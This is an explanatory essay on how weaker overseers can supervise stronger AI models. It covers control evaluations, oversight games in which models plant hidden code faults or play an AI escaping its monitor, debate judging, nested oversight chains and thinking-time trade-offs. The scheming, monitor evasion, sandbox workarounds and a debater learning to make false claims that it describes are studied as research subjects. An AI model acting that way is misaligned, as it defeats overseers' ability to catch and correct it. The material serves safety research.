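# Supervising a stronger model with a weaker overseer: thinking time, copying and the assumptions of control evaluations

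## What it means for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger model

AI companies use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and sometimes the checker is the less capable of the two. For instance, a company might let its best model write software and have a smaller model that it has more reason to trust read every change before it takes effect. Researchers who study scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker judges reliably supervise stronger systems, want to know when such arrangements work.

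Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned the software case into a game. They gave one language model a working Python program and told it to plant a hidden fault, so that the program still passed its ordinary tests but gave a wrong answer on one input of the model's choosing. A second model then read the code and looked for anything concealed. The first model won only if it met both conditions and the second model raised no alarm. They ran the game with many pairs of models, and the pairs that matter most for safety are those in which the second model is weaker.

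The reader in that game is the overseer, a person or trusted model that checks another model's work and can reject it. The writer is the supervised model, which is more capable and is not assumed to have good intentions. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable systems. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens, especially when the supervised model works at machine scale and speed, so they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone.

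A company could avoid the gap in capability by having its best model check itself. OpenAI does something close to this with an automatic code reviewer, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer is the same underlying model as the code writer, trained for a different task, and the researchers watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks. But if the model had bad intentions, a second copy would probably share them. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* deals with models that are scheming, which means secretly working against their developers' safety measures. It identifies only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, short of a research breakthrough, which is to show that a model is not capable enough to scheme. The overseer's weakness is therefore a large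 part of the reason to trust it. Redwood Research's *AI Control* warns that trustworthiness will become harder to verify as models get better at noticing that someone is testing them. The gap may therefore grow, because developers who cannot vouch for their newer models will have to use older ones as overseers.

### Whether a model wants to do harm, and whether it could

We can ask whether a potentially dangerous model wants to do harm, and whether it could do harm if it tried, despite its developers' safeguards. Redwood Research calls work on the first question "alignment" and work on the second "control". Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, makes much the same distinction between a model's motivations and its options.

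Good behaviour is poor evidence about a model's motives, because a reasonably intelligent model with bad intentions would also behave well while people were watching. Ability is easier to test, since evaluators can tell the model to cause as much harm as it can and see how far it gets. Computer security works on the same principle. A careful company assumes that some employees are disloyal and limits the damage any of them can do, rather than trying to prove that everyone is loyal.

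A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the supervised model were trying to defeat them. As Shah and colleagues describe it, a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts or retrains the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real harm, then records how often the model succeeds. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats that success rate as a direct measure of how much opportunity the safeguards still leave.

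A developer can argue in two ways that a model could not do serious harm. The simpler argument is that the model lacks the skill, so it could not do serious harm even without safeguards. Shah and colleagues thought this argument suited the models of early 2025 but might soon stop applying. The other argument is that the model has the skill, but someone supervising it would notice and step in. Only the supervision argument depends on the overseer, and it is the one developers need as models improve.

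Advocates of control acknowledge its limits. The red team must be at least as good at finding attacks as the model is, or its failure to find one proves little. Carlsmith worries most that advanced models may find strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise while they are under way. Redwood Research expects the approach to fail once the gap between trusted overseers and the strongest models grows too large. Even if control evaluations indicated a chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, Redwood would estimate the real chance at more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluations might be faulty.

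### What an overseer may hold besides skill

An overseer that is worse at the task may still be better placed. Six kinds of advantage come up repeatedly in work on oversight:

- Thinking time: an overseer that spends an hour on a decision the model made in seconds can follow up doubts that a quick reading would have passed over.
- Copies: the overseer can put one question to many instances of the model that cannot confer, and compare their answers.
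- Rewinding: by restoring the model to an earlier saved state, the overseer can try a second approach on a model that keeps nothing from the first.
- Information: the overseer may know which checks are in place while the model has to guess.
- Material power: the overseer controls the machines, accounts and permissions, so a model with a clever plan may lack the means to carry it out.
- The right to refuse: an overseer that cannot tell whether an action is safe can block it anyway.

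An overseer does not automatically have any of these. Redwood Research lists little serial thinking time, poor information about countermeasures and lack of practice among a scheming model's handicaps, but it is comparing the model with a red team that has weeks to prepare. An overseer on duty is in a worse position than that red team. Carlsmith points out that careful oversight may cost too much to apply to more than a fraction of a model's actions, and that it may come too late if the model takes its harmful actions within a short time. A human reviewer facing thousands of actions an hour has less thinking time per action than the model does.

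*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example of an overseer with the right to refuse. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. When it wants to do something outside, a separate agent running at a low reasoning setting approves or denies the request. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions reach this reviewer, which denies 7. Codex finds a safer route in 4 of those cases and stops to ask the user in the other 3. On these numbers, refusals interrupt little of the work. But an overseer that refused everything would be safe and useless, so the reviewer has to know when to refuse. Trębacz and colleagues say the system is no protection against scheming. A model that hides its purpose can make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the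 sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

The best reason to think a weaker overseer might succeed is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

Factoring a number takes longer than checking its factors, and the difference grows with the size of the number. In September 2026 the engineer Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old code-breaking challenge. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is a graphics processor working for a year). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, and an ordinary computer can check them by multiplying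 them in well under a second.

A check like this doesn't depend on trusting whoever supplied the answer, so an overseer could use it to accept work from a model it had every reason to distrust. Earlier that month another engineer, Eric Lu, had posted a 130-digit factor of a slightly smaller challenge number, RSA-260. He said almost nothing about how he had found it, apart from a doubtful remark about pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that a single division was enough to confirm the factor.

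Most work is not easy to check, and code falls somewhere in the middle. Writing a correct change can take a wide search, while showing that a proposed change is wrong may take one test. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults using a small fraction of the computation that the writer had used. But the test covered only faults that people had already found, and when they gave the reviewer less computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Both details weaken the result. Checking code is also limited because one bad output proves that a program has a fault, but failing to find a fault does not prove that there are none, and a supervised model with bad intentions would try to keep its faults hidden.

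Results in mathematics are similar. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very hard problems, three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions, and their verdicts agreed with those of human graders more often than their steps were right. That is encouraging, but a grader that approved every step would agree with the humans exactly as often as the steps were right, so the result shows only that the models graded better than that. Each model was also grading work at its own level, and no one was trying to deceive it.

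On some tasks, checking an answer is as hard as producing one, or harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) relates this to the number of correct answers. When there is only one, finding it is usually the hard part, but when there are a great many, producing one can be trivial while judging a borderline case is not. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks with the same number of links have the same structure can take far more work.

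An overseer's knowledge also limits what it can check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes checking computations from checking facts, which resembles picking a forgotten name from a list, and from judging matters of taste, which have no objective measure. Although an overseer can multiply two numbers it has never seen before, it cannot recognise a fact it never learned. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) examines cases where a model produces a correct answer among many attempts, but weak checkers' noisy and biased scores fail to identify it. Combining several weak checkers can help, but simply averaging their scores is unreliable because some checkers are much more accurate than others.

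Shah and colleagues give two examples of work that a person would struggle to check unaided. One is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose merit may become clear only many moves later. The other is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. For the contract, at least, a second model could help by searching for flaws and showing the human a few suspect lines, which the human could judge quickly.

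In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and the judge decides which is right. The method depends on a lie being harder to defend than to expose.

### Putting a number on the gap

To say how much any of these advantages is worth, researchers need a scale for the disadvantage it has to make up. Many borrow the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often each player wins. For an overseer facing a supervised model, the overseer's chance of winning is

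p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_model − E_overseer)/400))

where E_model and E_overseer are the two ratings. The 400 and the base of 10 are conventions from chess. If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, 10^0 is 1, and the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer is 200 points behind, the exponent is one half, 10^0.5 is about 3.16, and the overseer's chance is 1/4.16, or 24%. At 400 points behind it is 1/11, or 9%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten, so a deficit of 800 leaves it about 1%.

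Engels and colleagues calculate ratings from the results of play, so a rating describes how a player performs under particular conditions. An overseer's rating may rise if it has more time or better information, and these advantages can be measured in rating points. An advantage worth 200 points would raise an overseer's chance of winning from 9% to 24%, or from 24% to 50%.

How much protection a 9% chance of catching a harmful action provides depends on how many times the model has to get past the overseer. If a single action does the harm, 9% is close to no protection. If the harm takes ten separate actions and the overseer has an independent 9% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one about 61% of the time. Redwood Research counts catching the model in the act before a catastrophe as a success, so the 61% figure can be the relevant one. Assuming independence is generous, though,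 because an overseer that misses a trick once will probably miss it again.

The ratings in the formula are also specific to one game. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the other side. They compared both with a separate score for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model that is 400 points stronger in general may be much less than 400 points stronger at hiding a fault from a reader, and an overseer's chances at the same gap in general ability differ widely between games.

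## How success falls as the capability gap grows

An overseer's chance of winning a game depends on two ratings, its own and the supervised model's. To predict the effect of a wider capability gap, we therefore need to know how much each rating changes as a model's general capability increases. Engels and colleagues measured this in four games with 14 language models. The weakest was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and the strongest was the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT in early 2025.

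With a few exceptions, every model played both roles in every game. The paper calls the overseer the Guard and the supervised model the Houdini. For each pairing, the researchers recorded the fraction of games that the overseer won. They then fitted overseeing and evading ratings so that the win rates predicted by the Elo formula matched the recorded ones as closely as possible. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to all of them would leave every predicted win rate unchanged.

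### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues expected general ability to affect skill at any game differently across three ranges of ability. Below some minimum, players cannot play at all, so small differences in ability don't affect the results. Toddlers, for instance, all lose at chess. Above that minimum, skill rises with ability until players reach the best possible play. Further ability then gains them nothing, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

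As a formula, with g for general ability and E(g) for the rating in the game:

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

The two plateaus are at E₁ and E₂, and α is the slope of the line between them. If α is 0.5, 100 points of general ability add 50 points of skill at the game.

The researchers tested this on a simple counting game. Two players count upwards together, each adding between one and four at a turn, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 is certain to win, because the opponent must then say 17, 18, 19 or 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of them. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. Each language model read the rules and wrote a program to play the game, and the programs then played each other. The ratings showed all three stretches: a low plateau,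 a climb, and a high plateau where the models had found the winning rule.

Some of the weaker models were far from the curve. Engels and colleagues suspect this is because they measured general ability with Chatbot Arena scores, and voters there may like answers that aren't clever.

Among the strongest players, ratings for going first were all higher than ratings for going second. Even a highly skilled second player cannot beat an opponent who knows the rule, so the order of play matters more than differences in ability between strong players. An overseer would prefer to be in the first player's position.

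A supervised model that has reached its upper plateau gets no better at evading oversight as it becomes more capable, so the capability gap could keep growing without lowering the overseer's chance of success. But if the overseer has reached its own upper plateau, replacing it with a more capable model won't help.

### Four oversight games

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the mafia and the other five are villagers. Each night the mafia player removes a villager, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the mafia player, who wins if only one villager is left. The villagers represent the overseer. Both sides' ratings rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' rose faster, so extra ability helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving. The researchers tested only this arrangement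 of players, and a second mafia player or villagers of unequal ability might change the slopes.

The set-up for Debate comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The judge is the overseer, and the supervised model plays both debaters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Results were similar on two other question sets, and on a fourth the ratings for both roles were mostly flat.

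The debaters' line is flat largely because of the rules. A stronger model argues better for both the wrong answer and the right one, and the two effects roughly cancel. They would not cancel if the debaters cooperated to mislead the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues leave aside. The judges' rising line is also hard to interpret, because a correct verdict counts as a win however the judge reached it, and a more able judge may simply know more of the answers.

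For Backdoor Code, the game with the planted fault, the researchers used 225 competition-level programs. The overseer read each altered program five times, and its majority verdict counted. Overseers had the advantage in this game. Even the strongest supervised models won only slightly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. But the supervised models' ratings rose steeply with general ability while the overseers' hardly rose, so if both trends continued, the supervised models would eventually gain the advantage.

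The steep slope reflects programming skill more than skill at concealment, which makes it less alarming. More able models were better at producing a fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape notice. This source of improvement should run out once models produce a working fault nearly every time. However, the game may be a poor guide to concealment in large pieces of software, because it used single short programs whose faults people could often see at once. The scoring also doesn't count false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would never lose.

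The fourth game, Wargames, takes place in a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI system trying to escape, another plays the monitor that must contain it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is always the narrator. In each of five simulated months, both players submit five actions, and the narrator decides what happens and tells each player what that player would know. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Each pairing played 50 games. The pairings excluded Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often refused to take part.

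Overseers in Wargames improved with general ability. The paper describes their opponents' ratings as mostly constant, but in a blog post about the work, Engels and colleagues describe them as rising more slowly than the overseers'. Models at all levels used much the same mix of strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not win more often. The researchers had expected them to, so they tried to bring this about by limiting each side to five actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but the results changed little.

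Wargames is also the least realistic of the four games, because a player only has to describe a plan that convinces the narrator, not carry it out in a real company. The narrator was the second strongest of the 14 models, so it could probably follow the plans it was judging. Repeating the game with much stronger players would require a stronger narrator.

### What the slopes mean for an overseer

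A little algebra shows why the slopes matter so much. Suppose the overseer has general ability g and the supervised model has g + D, where D is the capability gap. On the sloping parts of their curves, the overseer's rating in the game is a_O + s_O·g and the model's is a_M + s_M·(g + D). Subtracting one from the other gives the overseer's lead:

lead = (a_O − a_M) + (s_O − s_M)·g − s_M·D

The first term is the head start that the rules of the game give the overseer. The last term is the number of points the overseer loses because of the gap, and for a given gap it depends only on the supervised model's slope. If that slope is 0.5, the overseer loses 200 points in the game from a gap of 400 points, and if it is zero, a gap of any size has no effect.

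The middle term gives the effect of both sides improving. Suppose the overseer's slope is 1 and the supervised model's is 0.5. If a new generation of models raises both by 200 points of general ability and leaves the gap unchanged, the overseer gains 100 points on the supervised model in the game. With the slopes swapped, the overseer loses 100 points per generation, in addition to its disadvantage from the gap, which is now 400 points.

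A steep slope for the overseer and a flat one for its opponent therefore favor the overseer. Engels and colleagues advise developers to look for forms of oversight that have both, along with a head start for the overseer. Debate and Wargames come close to having these slopes, while Backdoor Code has the head start but the wrong slopes. The advice depends on the slopes staying as they are. There is reason to expect this in Debate, because the debaters' skills offset each other. In Wargames, nobody knows why the opponents' line was so flat, and it might not stay flat for more capable models.

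### Chains of overseers

A company that trusts only a weak model could supervise a much stronger one in stages. The trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one. If that went well, the slightly stronger model would oversee one stronger still, and so on up to the model the company wants to use. This is nested oversight, which Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping. The chain works only if every step works, so if the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

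Let G be the general gap between the starting overseer and the final model, and let D now stand for the gap between their ratings in the game. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the company divides the climb into n equal steps. A supervised model with the same general ability as the starting overseer would have a game rating G points below the final model's, which puts it D − G points above the overseer's. The model in the first step is G/n points more able than that, so the overseer trails it by D − G + G/n. Both lines rise at the same rate, so every later step has the same deficit. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

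P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))]^n

With G = 500 and D = 300, the formula gives:

| Steps | General gap per step | Overseer's lead in the game | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | −300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | −50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | +33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | +75 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | 50 | +150 | 70% | 3% |

The chance of overall success is highest with two steps. Splitting the climb makes each step easier but adds another chance to fail. Going from one step to two nearly triples the chance of success at each step, which is just enough to make up for having to succeed twice. Further splits raise that chance by less. The overseer's lead cannot exceed the 200 points it would have over a model of equal general ability, however finely the company divides the climb. Even with a 200-point lead, the overseer wins only 76% of games,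 so it is almost certain to lose at least once in a long series.

The improvement from 15% to 18% is also small, and the best chain still fails more than four times in five. Nested oversight helps much more in games that strongly favour the overseer. With a general gap of 1,500 points and a game gap of 500, a single step succeeds about 5% of the time, while nine steps succeed about 93% of the time. But this requires the overseer to have a 1,000-point lead in the game over a model of equal general ability, enough to win 99.7% of games against it.

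In games like that, failure at any one step is rare, so the chance of failing somewhere in n steps is close to n times the chance of failing at one. Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps is then about G × ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points of general gap. In games at the other extreme, the supervised model evades at least as well as an equally able overseer detects. Every step is then worse than a coin toss, and in their calculations the best plan is a single step, so nesting oversight does not help.

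Oddly, the formula implies that oversight gets easier if the general gap, G, grows while the gap in the game, D, stays fixed, because models near the overseer's own level must then be poor at evading. In practice the two gaps usually grow together. When Engels and colleagues applied the method to the lines they had fitted for their four games, success generally fell as the general gap grew. At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game, they estimate success at 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

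Debate's success rate is misleadingly high because a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time, while random play would almost never win the other three games. At this gap, the overseer in Debate does barely better than chance. As the gap widens further, the estimated success rate settles near 50% in Debate and is close to zero in the other games by about 1,000 points.

The researchers wanted numbers like these because other dangerous technologies have them. US standards call for fewer than one aviation fatality per 100,000 flight hours and fewer than one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 years of operation. An AI developer would face the risk again with each new generation of models. If each generation carried a 1% chance of failure, and one failure meant losing control for good, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half after 69 generations. At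 the failure rates estimated for the four games, Debate would have about an even chance of failing in the first generation, and the other three would be very likely to fail.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be independent, so the estimates could be too low or too high. If whatever makes the first step succeed also makes the second succeed, a two-step chain might succeed nearly 43% of the time, as a single step does, rather than 18%. But an overseer might also pass a model with a small flaw that makes it a worse overseer later on, which the formula doesn't account for.

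A more basic problem is that winning one of these games does not make the supervised model trustworthy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer wins by raising the alarm, which shows that the supervised model is unfit to be an overseer. A company would still have to retrain that model, or find some other reason to trust it, before promoting it to overseer. None of the four games tests this step, so the chain calculation is best read as showing how errors multiply once someone has found a way to make each model trustworthy enough to oversee the next.

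### Checking the estimates against newer models

The 14 models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from 1103 to 1377. No overseer faced an opponent 400 points stronger, so the success rates at that gap come from extending the fitted lines past the data, and the estimates near 1,000 points extend them much further. The researchers assumed that the lines stay straight, although under their theory they eventually level off. The true rates could be higher or lower than estimated, depending on which side levels off first.

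Later work with newer models casts doubt on whether general ability predicts skill at overseeing. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had ten models play a four-player version of Mafia. One villager is eliminated before anyone speaks, which leaves the mafia player, a detective who knows who the mafia player is, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was right 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, was right 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Results this scattered would make it hard to fit a line to villagers' ratings, although deciding between two accusers is a narrower task than finding the culprit among six players.

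Costa and Vicente also found that a formula other than Elo's predicts the results well. The log-odds of a mafia win are v × (m − d), where m is the mafia player's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. Greater responsiveness therefore makes the villager a better overseer when the detective is the more convincing of the two, but a worse one when the mafia player is. The Elo formula cannot represent this because it gives the overseer a single rating.

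*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports something similar for models working as safety monitors. It compared nine monitors with the best possible score from the same information. When the evidence was clearest, they fell short by 39 points on average. The shortfall had no detectable relationship with capability, and several leading models were among the worst, giving the same verdict however strong the evidence became. A program of about 20 lines could reach the best possible score, and the models could nearly reach it once someone told them what to compare. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest relationship with capability, but better instructions clearly helped these monitors more than switching to a better model would have.

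Debate has had the most tests with stronger models, and the results are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges to answer before and after a debate, which separates what a judge learned from what it already knew. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Among the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% correct. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, a change that may be due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge can evidently score well after a debate that taught it nothing, so some of the rise in judges' ratings that Engels and colleagues found may come from judges knowing more beforehand.

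*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works and when it doesn't. A stronger model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge ruled on the answer. In three of five pairings, the judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it approved fewer wrong answers. The size of the capability gap did not explain which pairings benefited. One judge that gained from the critic solved 65% of the coding problems alone, compared with 74% for the stronger model it was paired with. Another judge, which gained nothing, solved 52%, compared with 65% for its stronger model.

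Two conditions fit the results. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's points for itself instead of trusting them. The first condition means that a gap between critic and judge can help the overseer, because the judge can use the critic's skill. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. It would explain why the general capability gap is so poor at predicting how well debate works.

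The format matters as well. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared ordinary debate with a version in which the two advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative version, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Switching from debate to the cooperative version would therefore make success fall less steeply as judges get weaker, even with the same judges and advisers. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, but it suggests that the slope depends on the rules and that developers should measure it again whenever they change them.

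Another weakness of all four original games is that the researchers only instructed their models to deceive, rather than training them to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred training, but they could not retrain the many commercial models in their sample. Training may well change the results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where models learned from a judge's rewards, debate helped overall, but one debater learned to make false claims about the other's case and the judge was easily swayed. A debater that learns a particular judge's weaknesses could get better at misleading it without becoming more capable in general, and a plot of evading skill against general ability would not show this.

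It is also hard to say where a human overseer would fall on these curves. Carro and colleagues ran their debates with human judges as well, in a study with 507 participants across all conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not rise when a single adviser argued for one answer. The researchers count people and small open models as the judges furthest below Claude Opus 4.5, yet people improved while none of the small models did. The people had more room to improve, because the study deliberately included many who started with a mistaken belief. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that ratings from games between language models compare the models only with each other. Such games therefore cannot show which kind of judge a human reviewer would resemble in other work.

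## How much skill extra thinking time or material can replace

To judge how far extra thinking time or material could make up for an overseer's lack of skill, we need to know how much of either is equivalent to a given amount of skill. This exchange rate is easiest to measure in board games, because researchers can change one resource and keep the rest of the game the same.

### Trading training compute for thinking time

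Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured such a rate for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks through self-play, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Each version then played 1,024 games against each of the others on the same board size.

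A program like this uses training compute to teach its network to guess which moves look promising, and thinking time to search ahead before each move. Jones could vary the two separately because a network trained with one amount of search can play with another.

In the middle range of ability, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two games in three. Jones compares this with a much simpler game, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. A player with r times as much compute as its opponent draws r of every r + 1 numbers, so the odds in its favour are r to 1. Ten times the compute therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, which correspond to 400 Elo points, fairly close to the 500 that Jones measured. If Hex works anything like this, a better player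 is one with a larger pool of strategies to pick from, though Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence.

On the 9×9 board, Jones then compared different ways of reaching the same rating. A network with ten times more training compute needed about fifteen times less thinking time. For an overseer with less training than the model it supervises, the exchange runs the other way. If the model had R times the overseer's training compute, the overseer needs T times the model's thinking time, where

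T = 15^(log₁₀ R) ≈ R^1.18

If the model has a tenfold lead in training, the overseer needs 15 times as much thinking time to make up for it. A hundredfold lead requires 225 times as much, and a thousandfold lead requires 15³ = 3,375 times as much. At a thousandfold lead, the overseer would need 56 minutes for a decision on which the model spent one second, and more than two days for one on which it spent a minute. The developer trains the model only once, but the overseer needs the extra time for every decision it checks.

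Jones had not expected thinking time and training to be so interchangeable, because thinking about one move seems to take much less computation. They are probably interchangeable because training has to prepare a network for every position it might meet, while thinking only has to deal with the one on the board.

The figure of 3,400 comes from applying the rule well beyond the range of Jones's data. The searches covered between 1 and 512 positions, so no network had more than 512 times the thinking time of another. By the formula, a 512-fold advantage would offset a training lead of about 200 times, but a network could have that advantage only over an opponent that searched one position. Against an opponent using Jones's standard search of 64 positions, a weaker network could search at most eight times as much, which offsets a sixfold lead in training.

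### Why more time can stop helping

When Jones gave a fixed network more and more thinking time, its rating followed an S-shaped curve. It rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. One curve of this shape, with t for thinking time, is

E(t) = E_min + (E_max − E_min) / (1 + (t₀/t)^k)

Here t₀ is the time at which the network has made half its possible gain, and k sets how steep the middle stretch is. As t grows, t₀/t shrinks towards zero and the rating approaches E_max. If E_max is lower than the rating the opponent reaches in its normal time, extra time cannot close the gap. For example, a weak network might climb from 1,000 points to 1,600 and stay there, while a strong one plays at 1,700 with almost no search. The fifteen-to-ten rate applies only to the steep part of the curve, before the rating levels off.

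The plateau exists because the search relies on the network to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network misjudges a certain kind of position, a longer search may repeat the mistake in more places. An exhaustive search would find perfect play on a 9×9 board however bad the network was, because the game is finite, but it would take far more computation than anyone has. Most work that an overseer checks has no finite list of possibilities to exhaust.

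Harder tasks allow larger gaps in skill. Each step up in board size added about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play, so the gap is about 3,000 points wider on a 9×9 board than on a 3×3 board.

An overseer that has stopped improving may still gain by using its time differently. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, tested one model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 400 puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model solved 15.5% when it answered in one go and 30% when it reasoned step by step. It solved 57.5% when several instances looked for patterns before another wrote a program to apply them, and 67.25% when the program-writing instance could also request a new search for patterns after a failure. Asking for more programs based on the same patterns soon stopped helping.

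That result is encouraging for overseer design, but each puzzle came with solved examples, so the system could run a candidate program on them and see whether it worked. An overseer reading a supervised model's plan usually has no such examples to check its verdict against.

### Computation, information and feedback in language models

Language models show the same trade between training and thinking, although the rate is less clear. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) used published versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, saved at different points in training. The researchers gave each version a maths problem and a worked solution containing a planted mistake. The model had to reach the right answer despite the mistake, which is closer to an overseer's job than playing Hex.

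The researchers made the models think for longer by twice adding the word "Wait" to the end of the text, so that weaker versions could catch up with stronger ones. They estimated training compute as 6nt and thinking compute as 2nw, where n is the number of parameters in the model, t is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trained on and w is the number of words it wrote. Among versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, those with more training needed less thinking compute to get the same number of problems right. Since n was the same for all of them, the versions with more training needed fewer words.

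Two nudges to continue cover only a small range of thinking time, so the experiment cannot show where the benefit would level off. Some of the apparent benefit of thinking longer may also have come from the hint in "Wait" that something was wrong. When the researchers replaced "Wait" with an admission that the solution contained a mistake, the models did much better than with no prompt, and results with "Wait" fell in between.

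Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, set out to separate these effects. They collected 194 short programs that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had got wrong, and gave six models one chance each to repair them. Before the repair, a model could receive any combination of three resources:

- Computation: a chance to write out a diagnosis and a plan, without running anything.
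- Information: a description of what the program has to do, prepared without reference to the failed attempt.
- Feedback: a report from running the failed program on a set of public tests.

The score was the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passed. A resource may be worth more to a model that has nothing else than to one that already has the other two, so Lyu and colleagues tried all eight combinations and averaged. If v is the score with the resources in brackets, the value of computation is

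β_C = ¼ × {[v(C) − v(none)] + [v(C,I) − v(I)] + [v(C,F) − v(F)] + [v(C,I,F) − v(I,F)]}

This average is called the Banzhaf value, after the lawyer who used it to measure voting power.

Computation added 13.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the six models, 5.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, and only 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. Information added between 6 and 14 points for every model, and feedback never added more than about 3. To check whether strong models gained little from computation because they could already repair most of the programs, the researchers looked at the 24 programs that all six models usually failed to repair. On these, information added 12 to 25 points, while computation still added only about 3 points for the two strongest models.

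If a weak overseer and a stronger model get the same extra time to plan, the overseer gains more and the gap narrows, but it may still be far too wide. On a second set of 126 failed repairs, taken from large software projects, Qwen3-14B scored 2.6% with no help and 12.5% with all three resources, including a description of the correct fix. GPT-5.6 scored 42.3% with no help.

The benefits of the resources also overlapped. In 21 of 36 comparisons of paired resources, the second resource added significantly less when the model already had the first, and it added significantly more in none. A plan and a test report, for instance, tended to fix the same failing programs. An overseer therefore cannot assume that its total advantage will equal the sum of advantages measured separately.

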